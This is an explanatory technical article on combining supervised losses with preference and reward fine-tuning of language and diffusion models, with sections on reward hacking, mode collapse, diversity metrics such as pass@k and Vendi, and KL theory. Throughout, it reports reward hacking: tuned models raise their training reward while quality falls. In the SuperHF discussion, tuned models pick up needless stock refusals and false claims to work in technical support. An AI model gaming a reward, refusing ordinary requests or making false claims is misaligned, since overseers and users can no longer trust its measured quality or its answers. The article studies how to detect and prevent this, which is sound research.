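# Adding supervised losses to preference-based fine-tuning of generative models: protection against reward hacking and the cost in output diversity

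## The two kinds of loss and the failures they are meant to prevent

A generative model produces text, images or video in response to a prompt. During pretraining, it learns to reproduce a very large body of existing material. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in documents, while a diffusion model, a common design for images and video, learns to remove noise added to pictures or clips. The pretrained model can imitate both good and bad material, so developers train it further towards the outputs people want. This later stage is called fine-tuning or post-training.

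Fine-tuning uses two kinds of loss, where a loss is a number that training reduces. A supervised loss raises the probability of given samples, so the model learns to imitate them. A preference or reward loss raises the probability of outputs that are rated highly by people or by a scoring program that stands in for them. Training on the reward loss alone has two well-known problems. The model can learn to produce outputs that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking, and it can keep producing the same few outputs. Many recipes therefore add a supervised loss, multiplied by a coefficient called the supervised weight, which sets how much imitation counts. Whether this helps with both problems or eases one while worsening the other depends a good deal on which samples the model imitates.

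### Imitating given samples

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a language model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. The supervised loss for text is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the samples in some collection $D$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

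The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the sample, given the tokens before it. Many papers call it the SFT loss, after "supervised fine-tuning".

This loss contains no information about what to avoid. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained the chat version of Meta's language model Llama 2 70B on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions both rose and stayed close together.

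A diffusion model does not readily yield the probability of a finished image, so its supervised loss takes another form. Training starts from a clean sample $x_0$, mixes in random noise $\epsilon$ to an extent set by a step number $t$, and compares that noise with the network's estimate of it, $\epsilon_\theta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,t,\,\epsilon}\big[\, w_t \,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon \rVert^2 \,\big]$$

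Here $x_t$ is the noisy sample, $c$ is the prompt and $w_t$ is a fixed weight for each step. The loss is small when the network accurately separates the added noise from the picture. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recall in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* the classical result that minimising this loss brings the model's distribution closer to that of the samples, as the likelihood loss does for text.

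### Training on preferences and rewards

People often find it easier to judge an answer than to write a good one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used such judgements to train its InstructGPT models. Contractors first wrote demonstrations, and the developers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these with the supervised loss. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the developers trained a reward model $r(x,y)$ to predict the rankings. The usual assumption is that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Finally, the developers used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model to earn a high reward.

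That last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

that is, the average reward of the model's own outputs, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before this step. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie, and $\beta$ sets its strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives two reasons for having it: it keeps the model near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety by preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers.

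The same paper introduced DPO, a method that needs no separate reward model. The KL-penalised objective has a known optimum, and from it one can express the reward through the ratio of the tuned model's probability to the reference model's. Write $s_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the logarithm of that ratio. With $\beta s_\theta$ in place of the reward, the formula for human preferences yields a loss on pairs of responses:

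$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

The loss compares the probabilities of the two responses, each taken relative to the reference model, and falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order count for more. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall even as the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. This became one of the main reasons for adding a supervised term.

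*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which stays with reinforcement learning but simplifies PPO. For each prompt the model produces a group of $G$ outputs, 64 in the original work, and a reward model or an automatic check of the answer gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO converts each score into an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

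An output that beats the average of its own group has a positive advantage, and one that falls short has a negative advantage. If two of four answers are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones of −1. The algorithm then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

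where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that produced the sample. In words, tokens from above-average outputs gain probability, tokens from below-average outputs lose it, and the clipping removes the incentive for large jumps in a single update. Not every later version retains the penalty at the end. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, leaves it out when training on mathematics problems with a rule-based check.

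### Reverse and forward KL

The penalty in these formulas is the reverse KL, which averages over samples from the tuned model. Exchanging the two models gives the forward KL, which averages over samples from the reference model, or from a dataset in its place:

$$\text{reverse: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] \qquad\quad \text{forward: } \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\right]$$

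The reverse KL is large when the tuned model often produces outputs that the reference model almost never would, and the forward KL is large when the tuned model has nearly stopped producing outputs that the reference model does produce. Researchers therefore call the reverse KL mode-seeking and the forward KL mode-covering, where a mode is a distinct kind of output with substantial probability. Covering every mode does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that the reverse KL worked better in its mathematics experiments, and says this is probably because the forward KL kept the outputs more random than is useful for that task.

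The forward KL has a close connection with the supervised loss. For any fixed source of samples $q$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \Vert \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log q(y\mid x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$$

and training can change only the right-hand term, which is the supervised loss on samples from $q$. Adding a supervised loss to reward training thus amounts to adding a forward KL penalty, with the difference that $q$ need not be the reference model. It is whatever distribution the samples happen to come from.

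### Reward hacking and mode collapse

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. It happens because a reward model learns from limited data and makes errors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation can turn small errors into systematic exploitation as the generative model moves to outputs on which the reward is unreliable. In text, the typical signs are repetition, excessive length and an exaggerated style, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review. In video, Ye and colleagues found that two GRPO-style methods raised the automatic reward of the Cosmos2.5 model, but people in blind comparisons preferred the videos it made before tuning.

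Sharpness here means how strongly a model's probability concentrates on a few outputs for a given prompt, not how crisp an image looks. Tuning is meant to cause some sharpening, since a model should nearly always give the right answer to a mathematics problem that has only one. Mode collapse is extreme sharpening, where whole kinds of acceptable output almost never appear.

A small example shows the difference between reward hacking and loss of diversity. Suppose a prompt has three possible outputs. A and B are equally good, with a quality of 1, and C is bad, with a quality of 0. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, taken from a similar example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). In the first case, a faulty reward model gives A and B a score of 1 and C a score of 2, and tuning makes all three outputs equally likely.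 In the second, the reward is accurate, but the tuned model produces only A.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward, before tuning | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| Faulty reward, after tuning | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Accurate reward, before tuning | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Accurate reward, after tuning | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

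With the faulty reward, the model has hacked the reward, which has gone up while quality has gone down, although the outputs are more varied than before. With the accurate reward, there is no hacking, but the model no longer produces B, which was as good as A. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that a pure reward objective permits this, because shifting all the probability to one of several equally rewarded outputs is also an optimal solution.

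The forward KL distinguishes these two outcomes much more clearly than the reverse KL does. The reverse KL from the reference model is about 0.68 for the hacked model and 0.71 for the collapsed one. The forward KL is only 0.32 for the hacked model but infinite for the collapsed one, because the collapsed model never produces B and the reference model still does. The reverse KL does penalize collapse, as the 0.71 shows, but the penalty is finite, so a large enough gain in reward outweighs it. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, overstates this weakness by claiming that a model can collapse to a single mode under the reverse KL without any penalty.

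Papers differ on whether lost diversity counts as reward hacking. Ye and colleagues list it among the symptoms, whereas *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026), also on image models, describes collapse onto a few high-reward modes first, with hacking as a further problem that more optimisation can cause. The distinction matters in practice. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) observes that scoring outputs one at a time cannot reveal mode collapse, since each collapsed output may be of high quality. Lanchantin and colleagues found a mild form of this when they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invent 10,000 random characters. More than one in ten had the first name Astrid, a problem that shows only across many samples.

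### Early combinations of the two losses

The practice of mixing the losses is older than most of the theory about it, and its purpose has shifted. In 2022 the developers of InstructGPT found that reinforcement learning made their models worse on public language benchmarks, so they added the log-likelihood of ordinary pretraining text to the reward objective to preserve old skills. They used a KL penalty to protect against overoptimisation, and the added term made little difference to which outputs the contractors preferred. In 2023 *ImageReward* tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image model since superseded, by alternating between updates on a learned reward and updates on the denoising loss, which used images and captions from the public LAION collection. The denoising updates were meant to avoid rapid overfitting and stabilise the tuning.

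For preference data, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, describe two methods from about the same time as DPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF, which both combine a ranking loss with a likelihood term on one good response. In 2024 the term reached DPO. Pang and colleagues noticed that plain DPO lowered the probability of the correct solutions in their pairs, and they trained instead on

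$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\frac{-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the supervised weight and $|y_w|$ the length of the preferred response. With this loss the probability of the correct solutions rose. In the same year Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, arrived at nearly the same formula from theory and argued that the supervised term limits reward hacking. The recipe has outlived the models on which its inventors tried it: *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the loss of Pang and colleagues and reports better results than with plain DPO.

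### Four sources of supervised samples

These recipes share a formula but differ in their samples, which come from four main sources. The first is outside data, such as the pretraining text used for InstructGPT or the LAION images, which has no particular connection with the reward. The second is the preferred responses in a preference dataset, which Liu, Lu and colleagues used in their experiments. The third is the reference model. Liu, Lu and colleagues' theory would equally allow samples from it, and Ye and colleagues accept synthetic videos from it where real data is lacking. The fourth is the model being trained, since developers can score its outputs and train it to imitate the ones with a high reward.

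The boundaries are not always clear. Most of the preferred responses used by Pang and colleagues were correct solutions that their own model had just generated, and they added human-written solutions so that every problem had a correct one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also filters outputs by correctness, but takes them from the initial model. *DeepSeekMath* compared it with an online version that takes them from the current model. The two performed about equally well early in training, but the online version later did clearly better on both benchmarks. Changing only the origin of the samples therefore affected accuracy, but the comparison did not address diversity.

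The origin of the samples affects diversity because a supervised loss pulls the model towards the distribution of the samples it is trained on. In the example above, samples from the reference model contain A and B in equal numbers, and filtering them with an accurate reward removes C without changing that balance. If the model has drifted and produces A nine times as often as B, its own high-reward samples have the same imbalance, and training on them does not correct it.

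*RefMix* (Kim, Simon and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a drift can reinforce itself in image models that train on their own scored outputs. If the model produces a distinct, high-reward kind of image with probability $p$, the chance that a pool of $N$ samples contains at least one is $1-(1-p)^N$. For a pool of 24, this is about 21 per cent when $p = 0.01$ and just over 2 per cent when $p = 0.001$. A kind of image missing from the pool receives no direct supervision in that update, so it tends to become rarer in the next pool. A larger pool only partly helps, because it requires more computation and its samples still come from the same narrowing model.

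## How diversity and reward hacking are measured

Studies of supervised losses need to measure how much a model's outputs differ from one another and whether a rise in reward still reflects a rise in quality. Researchers measure diversity from the model's probabilities, from the words or pictures it produces, or from counts of different answers, and these methods can give opposite results for the same model.

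### Entropy and collision probability

At each position in a response, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Token entropy measures how evenly it spreads that probability:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Token entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. Researchers usually average it over the positions of many sampled responses. Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole responses. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so researchers estimate it by averaging $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over sampled ones. Sequence entropy accumulates with each token, so it tends to be higher when responses are longer.

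Neither kind of entropy measures differences in meaning. A model that alternates between "sofa" and "couch" has higher entropy at those words, even if it writes the same story every time. A single uncertain token near the start may determine whether the story is a comedy or a tragedy, but add almost nothing to the average entropy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore separates the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based tuning affect the two differently. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) cite a case where a model tuned on its own demonstrations had higher token entropy than one tuned by reinforcement learning, but was less likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts.

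Collision probability is the chance that two independent outputs for the same prompt are identical, $C = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^2$. Its inverse, $1/C$, is the effective number of choices. For example, a model with five equally likely outputs has a collision probability of 1/5 and five effective choices. Exact repeats of a long text are too rare to count, so *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) also uses a version that averages a similarity score between 0 and 1 over pairs of outputs. For computer programs, the score is based on syntax trees, so formatting and variable names don't affect it.

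Common outputs dominate the collision probability, so it is a poor measure for detecting the loss of rare ones. Suppose a model gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and splits the other 10 per cent evenly among a hundred rare answers. If tuning replaces those hundred with a single answer, the effective number of choices (the inverse of the collision probability) falls only from 1.23 to 1.22, while the entropy falls by more than half, from 0.79 to 0.33 (in natural logarithms).

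### Measures of wording and meaning

Distinct-n pools a set of outputs and divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number. "The cat sat" and "the cat ran" contain four two-word sequences, of which three are different, so distinct-2 is 0.75. The score tends to fall as outputs get longer, because a longer text has more chances to repeat itself. Self-BLEU measures how many word sequences each output shares with the others, using BLEU, a score from machine translation. A high self-BLEU means low diversity. Both measures depend only on wording, so ten paraphrases of one idea score as diverse, and random words score as even more diverse.

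Embedding similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of outputs, after a separate network has turned each output into a vector. This measure counts paraphrases as similar, but the result depends on which features the network has learned to encode. If the vectors mainly reflect topic, two stories about a shipwreck will have a high similarity even when their plots have nothing in common.

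An average over pairs also hides how the outputs are grouped. The Vendi score retains some of this information. It starts from the table of similarities $K$ between $n$ outputs, where each output has similarity 1 with itself, and takes the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$, which sum to 1:

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 if all $n$ outputs are identical and $n$ if none resembles another, so it can be read as an effective number of different outputs. Eight outputs in two groups of four, identical within a group and completely unlike across groups, have an average pairwise similarity of 3/7 and a Vendi score of 2. Eight outputs that each have a similarity of 3/7 with every other one have the same average but a Vendi score of 5.3. The score cannot exceed the number of samples, so it is unsafe to compare between studies that drew different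 numbers. Any weakness in the similarity measure also affects the score.

To measure diversity in images, researchers generate several pictures from one prompt and average a perceptual distance over the pairs. LPIPS compares the pictures patch by patch, using features from an image-recognition network with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. It responds strongly to texture and to where things are in the frame, so a slight shift of the same scene can count as variety. DreamSim uses an embedding tuned on human judgements of whole images and responds more to pose, layout and content. Neither distance shows which kinds of picture the model has stopped producing. Recall addresses this by estimating how much of a reference set of images the model's images still cover.

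A model's images can become more different from one another while covering less of the reference set. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version that uses CADS, a technique that changes only how the model draws samples. CADS raised two measures of spread, DreamSim diversity from 0.75 to 0.78 and the Vendi score from 79 to 83, but lowered recall, which measures coverage, from 1.00 to 0.66.

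### Within a prompt and across prompts

Each of these measures can be applied to two collections of outputs, as Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) explained in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Per-input diversity measures how much many outputs for the same prompt differ, averaged over prompts. Cross-input diversity takes one output for each of many prompts and measures how much those outputs differ. A model that gives a different answer to each question, but repeats that answer whenever the question is asked again, has no per-input diversity and high cross-input diversity. Adding the same apology to every output reduces both kinds of diversity.

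Methods can rank in opposite orders on per-input and cross-input diversity. *ORPO* (2024), which introduced a method that adds a preference term to the supervised loss, measured both with text embeddings, using eight samples per prompt for the per-input score. ORPO gave lower per-input diversity than DPO on both language models tested, but higher cross-input diversity on one of them, Phi-2.

Low cross-input diversity is often a sign of habits that a reward model has encouraged. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) scored the overlap between pairs of answers from the same question dataset using METEOR, a translation metric that also matches synonyms and word stems. They treated high overlap as a sign of reward hacking because their tuned models had picked up stock refusals, irrelevant platitudes and false claims to work in technical support.

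Cross-input tests of image models can also use prompts that explicitly request variety. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents 3,200 prompts that request particular faces, artistic styles, layouts or lighting, and measures whether the images differ accordingly. Tuning the image model FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to such models, reduced its coverage of artistic styles from 0.179 to 0.044. Failing to produce a style the user requested is a more serious loss than having a narrow default style.

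### Distinct answers and pass@k

When a problem has a short final answer, one can measure diversity by counting the different answers. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) uses diff@k, the average number of different answers among $k$ samples. It reports that reinforcement learning lowered diff@k even on questions for which every answer so far had been wrong, so the drop on those questions cannot come from the model settling on the right answer.

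The more common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, this chance is $1-(1-p)^k$. In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting the observed success rate in its place gives an estimate that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead drew $n$ samples, with $n \ge k$, counted the $c$ correct ones, and calculated

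$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of all groups of $k$ samples that contain no correct answer. Each group has probability $(1-p)^k$ of containing none, so the expected share is also $(1-p)^k$ and the estimate is unbiased. They used 200 samples per problem for values of $k$ up to 100.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and three models each produce eight answers:

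| | Sampled answers | Different answers | Entropy (bits) | pass@1 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 12 four times, 15 four times | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Model Q | 12 four times, then 10, 14, 15, 18 | 5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Model R | 12 twice, then 9, 10, 14, 15, 18, 20 | 7 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.79 |

For Model Q, the answer 12 has a share of 1/2 and each of the other four has a share of 1/8, so the entropy is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot \tfrac18 \cdot 3 = 2$ bits. Only one of the 70 ways to choose four of its eight answers avoids every correct answer, so pass@4 is $1 - 1/70$, or about 0.99. The simpler formula, with the observed success rate of one half, gives 0.94.

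Models P and Q have the same pass@k at every $k$, although Q's answers have twice the entropy. Model R has the highest entropy and the lowest pass@k, because the variety in its answers comes from different mistakes. The table does not show whether Model Q's four correct solutions used four methods or one.

Rath and colleagues observed this kind of disagreement in trained models. They tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems, using either GRPO or a supervised loss on the shortest correct solution among eight that the model generated. In all three training runs, GRPO lowered token entropy, answer entropy and the number of different answers, while the supervised loss raised all three measures. Yet pass@8 was 0.914 for GRPO and 0.910 for the supervised loss, and pass@32 was 0.969 and 0.972, differences too small to separate the methods on 100 test problems.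 Only pass@1 clearly differed, at 0.634 for GRPO and 0.571 for the supervised loss.

Part of the gap in answer counts came from accuracy, since a model that is right more often has fewer wrong answers to count. Rath and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on only the correct solutions from two of the three runs. Distinct-3 was 0.436 for GRPO and 0.512 for the supervised loss, and GRPO still scored lower when they cut all solutions to the same length. This is good evidence that the GRPO solutions were less varied in wording, but distinct-3 can't show that they used fewer methods.

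Many papers use pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of diversity. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), for instance, treats pass@1 as a measure of exploitation and pass@k at large $k$ as a measure of exploration, and also tracks entropy. There is some basis for this, because a benchmark averages over many problems. If tuning reduces the chance of a correct answer on a hard problem from 1 per cent to zero, pass@256 on that problem drops from 0.92 to 0, while pass@1 hardly changes. Pass@k at large $k$ can therefore show that tuning has put some problems out of the model's reach, but not that it has narrowed the range of correct solutions to a problem the model can still solve.

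Guessing can also inflate pass@k. Blind guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 0.90, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparisons. Numerical answers can be guessed too. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) used a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and an untuned model solved all of them when given 8,192 attempts at each. They propose Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the samples are correct. For example, a model that is right half the time on every problem has a pass@1 of 0.5, and so does one that is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the rest. The first has the higher pass@2 (0.75 against 0.5), but the second has the higher Cover@0.8 (0.5 against 0).

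Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature, with higher temperatures making sampling more random. Chen, Tworek and colleagues found that one of their models did best at pass@1 with a temperature of 0.2 and at pass@100 with 0.8. A comparison at a single temperature can therefore favour one model at large $k$ for reasons that have little to do with its training. Pass@k requires a way to recognise the correct answer. Their strongest model had a correct program among 100 samples for 77.5 per cent of problems, but choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved only 44.5 per cent.

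### Comparison at equal quality

A diversity score alone is a poor measure of a model's usefulness, because the easiest way to raise it is to produce worse outputs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that untuned models were the most diverse on average across 15 tasks. Much of the diversity lost in tuning came from poor outputs. On two sets of news summaries, an AI judge preferred the untuned models' outputs in only 26 to 48 per cent of comparisons, against 83 to 95 per cent for the fully tuned models.

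One remedy is to discard the bad outputs before measuring diversity. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* does this with "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among outputs that reach a quality threshold. This score can rise because the good outputs differ more or because more outputs are good, so a reader who wants to know about mode collapse needs the two reported separately.

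Another remedy is to compare methods at the same reward. During tuning, reward usually rises while diversity falls, so any method that has trained for less time will look more diverse. Suppose method A finishes with a diversity of 0.30 and method B with 0.40. If A's diversity was also 0.40 when its reward equalled B's final reward, stopping A at that point would have given the same reward and diversity as B. This comparison is particularly important for a supervised loss, which can preserve diversity simply by slowing the rise in reward.

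A reward–diversity frontier extends the comparison to many levels of reward. Researchers save the model at intervals, or train it several times with different penalty strengths, and plot each version by its reward and its diversity. The frontier consists of the versions that no other version of the same method beats on both. A better method has a frontier further out, whereas a change that only slows training moves the model along the same frontier. Mukobi and colleagues made this kind of comparison by varying the weight of a KL penalty from 0 to 0.5. Starting from an instruction-tuned model instead of a base model widened the range of weights that gave both high reward and varied answers.

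Headline figures do not always compare diversity at equal reward. Liu, Li and colleagues report that their method, DRIFT, gives between 3.88 and 81.42 per cent more diversity at matched reward. Those percentages match averages over final models whose rewards were far from equal. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the PickScore reward, DRIFT reached 0.92 and the other tuned models between 0.55 and 0.65. DRIFT was ahead on average in both reward and diversity, so the direction of the result holds, but the percentages do not measure the gap at equal reward. A frontier also has a weakness, because its horizontal axis is usually the reward used in training. If one method has hacked that reward and another has not, the two can differ in quality at the same reward.

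### Outputs that are too varied

A model's output can be too diverse. If 90 per cent of a population answers yes to a survey question, a model meant to imitate that population should also answer yes 90 per cent of the time. Two people chosen at random give the same answer with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Two answers from a model that answers yes half the time match with probability 0.50, so the model's answers are more varied than those of the people it should represent.

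Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of the target data. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as the data, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. In the survey example the ratio is 0.61. When the researchers compared generated programs with human ones, they found some language models above 1 and others below it. Where suitable data exists, the ratio gives a target for diversity, which a raw score does not. Using it requires choosing which data the model should match, and that choice is seldom obvious for a chatbot or an image generator.

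### Signs of reward hacking

Researchers cannot detect reward hacking from the training reward alone, so they need a second measure that the training did not optimise. They usually track both during training and look for the point where the reward keeps rising while the other measure levels off or falls.

A held-out reward model is the cheapest way to check for reward hacking. Mukobi and colleagues divided their preference data by prompt, trained one reward model on each half, and used one for tuning and the other for testing. The two gave similar scores to the same answers throughout. But when GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers, it rated some tuned models poorly even though their held-out reward had gone up. A gap between the training reward and the held-out reward is good evidence of hacking, but the absence of a gap is weak evidence against it, because reward models trained on the same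 kind of data are likely to share errors.

Scorers of a different design give a stronger test. Chen, Hu and colleagues tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPS-v2.1, a reward model for images, with two existing methods and scored the results in several other ways:

| | HPS-v2.1 (trained reward) | CLIP (match to prompt) | Aesthetic score | GenEval (requested objects) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.310 | 0.315 | 6.42 | 0.663 | 1.670 |
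| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.293 | 6.07 | 0.522 | 1.664 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.283 | 5.89 | 0.517 | 1.703 |

The trained reward rose while the match to the prompt, the aesthetic score and the accuracy of requested objects all fell, which is a clear pattern of reward hacking. But ImageReward, a model of human preferences, barely changed under one method and rose under the other, so a study that used it as the only check would have found no problem. GenEval is especially informative because it tests whether the requested objects are present, which makes it less susceptible to a bias towards glossy pictures.

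Blind human comparison is the closest measure of the quality that a reward model is supposed to predict. People see two outputs for the same prompt in random order, without knowing which model made which, and choose the better one. Ye and colleagues collected such votes on Cosmos2.5 videos. These votes can show that people prefer the original model even though the tuned one has a higher reward, and they are stronger evidence of this than any automatic score.

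Human votes also have limits. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 100 independent votes split 60 to 40, the true preference could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70 per cent. Voters may also like the same superficial features as the reward model, especially if they judge quickly. A win against one opponent is not enough to rank a model. Using GPT-4 in place of human voters, Mukobi and colleagues found three models where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Votes on single outputs also cannot reveal mode collapse.

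The last test is the supervised loss on held-out real data, which is the negative log-likelihood for human-written text or the denoising loss for images or clips. A large rise during reward training indicates that the model now gives little probability to things people write or photograph. The loss is sensitive to missing kinds of output for the same reason the forward KL is. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of the model and the data differ by at most the square root of the forward KL. If the forward KL between the model and the data is 0.01, their collision probabilities therefore differ by at most 0.1.

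The loss on real data is much less sensitive to bad outputs that the model has added. If a model copies the data distribution perfectly nine times in ten and produces nonsense the tenth time, its loss per response is at most 0.105 higher than that of a perfect copy, since $-\log 0.9 = 0.105$. A rise in the loss is not necessarily a bad sign, because a model that always gives the best answer also assigns less probability to the mixed answers found in real data. When a recipe includes a supervised term on the same kind of data, training lowers this loss directly, so a low value shows only that the model learned to imitate the data. Evidence that the term prevented hacking has to come from human votes or from scorers not used in training.

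## Theory: why reward optimisation and training on the best samples narrow the output

Fine-tuning loses some diversity because of limited data or imperfect optimisation, but it would lose some even if training worked perfectly. We can calculate this second loss from the target distribution, the distribution over outputs that exactly optimises the training objective. If the target is narrow, better optimisation brings the model closer to a narrow result. The calculation is the same for every prompt, so the formulas can omit the prompt $x$.

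### The target under a reverse KL penalty

Written as sums over outputs, the reward objective with its reverse KL penalty is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Since $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm. With $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \Vert \pi^*) + \beta \log Z, \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

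Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The target is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled to sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* treats this as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

The constant $Z$ cancels when one output's probability is divided by another's:

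$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to argue that a narrow model is often the optimum of the objective itself.

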